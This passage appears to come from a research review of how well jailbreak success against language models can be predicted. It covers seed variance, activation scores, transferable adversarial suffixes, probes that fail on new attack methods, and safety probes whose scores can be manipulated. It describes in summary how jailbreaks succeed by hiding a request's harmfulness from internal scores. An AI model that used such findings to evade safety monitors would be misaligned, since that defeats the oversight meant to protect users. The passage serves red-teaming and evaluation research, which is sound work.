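Most of the change comes from a new pretraining run, even on the same data, and changing the data as well makes little difference. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, so only hardware, software and small numerical variations could differ. The resulting models correlated with each other and with the original at just 0.844.

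The best attack changed even more often. Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one stayed the same in 67% of model pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Each template's success rate came from 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes reflect sampling noise.

The data recipe has a large effect on how often attacks succeed against a model, but much less effect on which prompts succeed. After correcting for judge errors, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average vulnerability to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed, although the confidence intervals are wide. One model per recipe is still a poor sample. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23% of the time, relative to the average of all six models from each recipe.

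The paper's results show less disagreement than its title may suggest. A correlation of 0.811 means success rates on one model account for about two-thirds of the variation between prompts on the other. The top 10% of prompts on one model were 93% as effective on another model trained on the same data. A tester can therefore reuse a broad set of strong attacks on a retrained model, but can't rely on their exact ranking.

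These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the judge missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. In the human labels for four of the models, those from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely.

Nobody seems to have measured how much susceptibility slopes differ between pretraining runs. Until someone does, a slope from one model is weak evidence about the training method that produced it.

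### Predicting success from a model's activations

A score based on activations could in principle predict whether an attack prompt will succeed before the model writes anything. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score that uses the model's attention patterns to estimate how harmful a request is. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests, both plain and inside a jailbreak "wrapper". The wrappers raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

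The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for wrapped ones. But when Luo and colleagues used it to separate the 27 successful attacks from the 73 failures, the AUROC was 0.220. The successful attacks usually scored as less harmful than the failed ones, perhaps because hiding a request's harmfulness helps a jailbreak work. A filter based on the score blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

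This experiment also compared how well a level and a change predict success. The model refused 95 of the requests in plain form, and 23 of these succeeded once wrapped. The wrapped prompt's harmfulness score predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.254, while the change in score between the plain and wrapped versions gave 0.421. Lower values went with success in both cases, so reversing the rankings gives 0.746 for the level and 0.579 for the change. The level therefore predicted success much better. This is one score on one model with few successes, and a harmfulness score isn't the log-odds of compliance, but the result does show that we can't assume a change will predict success better than a level.

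A different internal change has a much stronger link with success. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied nonsense suffixes that make a model answer harmful requests. For each of four open models, they took 100 suffixes made for each of 100 requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. They measured how far each suffix moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction, v:

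suffix push = (activations for the request alone)·v − (activations for the request with the suffix)·v

In logistic regressions, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and 35 in Llama 2, with the other two models in between. These are the closest existing results to a test of whether a per-unit slope predicts attack success. But the regressions measure how success varies with the push, so they can't be used to predict how much push a model will receive per token of a future attack.

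These regressions also aren't forecasts, because Ball and colleagues fitted and assessed them on the same data and could measure a suffix's push only once they had the suffix. Before adding a suffix, they could measure how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, but this was a worse predictor, and on its own it significantly predicted success in only one of the four models. The suffix push predicted success when suffixes made for Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen, but had no significant effect when suffixes made for Qwen were used on Llama 3.2, where very few attacks worked.

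Measures taken closer to the model's output may predict attack success more accurately. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to words typical of compliance with those it gives to words typical of refusal. In a check on 60 cases with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference between these scores separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.964. Few attacks succeeded, so the paper treats this only as a sanity check. The difference also measures how close the model is to complying rather than how quickly it got there.

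An accurate internal score may be easy to manipulate. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) tested scores from ten models by making small changes to the activations used to calculate them. The AUROC fell almost to zero in every model, so the rankings almost completely reversed. The models' responses stayed the same because the changes affected only the scoring. A large change in a score therefore need not mean a change in behaviour. This attack requires direct access to activations, and the result doesn't show that someone could do the same with text.

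### Attacks of a new kind

Predicting success is harder when an attack differs from those used to train the predictor. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers, called probes, to predict success from five models' activations. When the test included the same methods as the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

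Kirch and colleagues then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. If so, a model's response to one kind of attack may poorly predict its response to another, which would limit predictions from slopes as well as from probes.

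Luo and colleagues later obtained better results by training a new predictor on the outcomes of attacks, using the same internal features as their harmfulness score. On requests not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with wrappers seen in training and 0.875 with a family of wrappers left out of training. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, it reached 0.725. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651 there, so reading the activations gave a modest advantage.

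These results show that activations contain information about whether an attack will succeed. They don't overturn the earlier finding, because the wrapper families were all templates, and a new template is a smaller change than a new attack method. Luo and colleagues don't claim their predictor would work across different kinds of attack.

### Is any of these scores a slope?

| Study | What it measures | Requires the attack prompt itself? | Tested on new attacks? | Compared with direct sampling? |
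|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm and colleagues | A model's position among other models, combined with its level | No | New categories of request from the same benchmark | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Level on an axis trained on outcomes | Yes | No, only new system prompts | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Level for each prompt on a related model | Yes | No | Direct sampling is the method |
| Luo and colleagues | Level, and the change caused by a wrapper | Yes | New wrapper families, for the level only | No |
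| Ball and colleagues | Change caused by a suffix | Yes | Existing suffixes on new requests | No |
| Kirch and colleagues | Level | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies measures a model's slope in advance and uses it to predict how a new attack will perform. Li and colleagues measured slopes, in attack success per unit of steering multiplier. Their results suggest that models could rank differently by slope than by attack success rate without steering. The larger Qwen models had lower unsteered rates than the smaller ones, but their rates changed more when steered. Steering also had a much larger effect on requests with a jailbreak, so a slope measured without one could be far too low.

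Other work has tested predictions about the shape of a curve. Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossover points, and Arora and colleagues extrapolated curves from their early parts. Both predicted the effect of more of the same kind of input. A certified radius is no substitute, because it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

### The missing test

In a convincing test, researchers would measure each model's slope in a stated unit, with neutral text of equal length as a control, and record their predictions before running the attacks. The attacks should use different methods, not just different wording, and target different requests. The same judge should score every model, with human labels to correct its errors. The test could use any slope, including one based on steering or Fisher susceptibility. No published study appears to have run such a test.

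The most important comparison is with direct sampling that uses the same number of model answers. Suppose a tester measures a slope by running 500 requests with four lengths of adversarial text and a neutral control for each length, which takes 4,000 answers. If the tester instead collected 4,000 answers using attacks drawn at random from a known pool, the estimated success rate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. A slope can't improve much on that estimate for attacks in the pool, so to be useful it has to predict something the sample doesn't cover.

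Measured slopes may help predict the success of longer attacks. The invented Models A and B from earlier are equally vulnerable at 16 shots, but Model B is much more vulnerable at 64. Sampling only at 16 shots would miss this difference, while slopes measured from 4 to 16 shots could reveal it. If long attacks take a lot of compute, this could save much of it. Researchers would need to compare slopes fairly with direct sampling, for example by letting direct sampling use success rates at several short lengths. They should also check whether the slope improves on predictions from the baseline alone.

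The number of models matters as much as the number of answers. If slopes and later success rates correlated at 0.5 across 20 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. With the 79 models that Helm and colleagues used, it would run from 0.31 to 0.65. Noisy slopes would also make a real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in measured slopes were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. Including several pretraining runs of the same model would show whether its slope comes from the training method or from one particular run.

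The analysis must also keep the requests that no attack breaks. In one of Biroli's calculations, leaving these out reduced the average barrier for Llama from 2.75 to 2.05, which would make a typical request seem about twice as easy to break on each attempt. Leaving them out of a predictive test would hide the difference between a model that eventually complies with every request and one that keeps refusing some.
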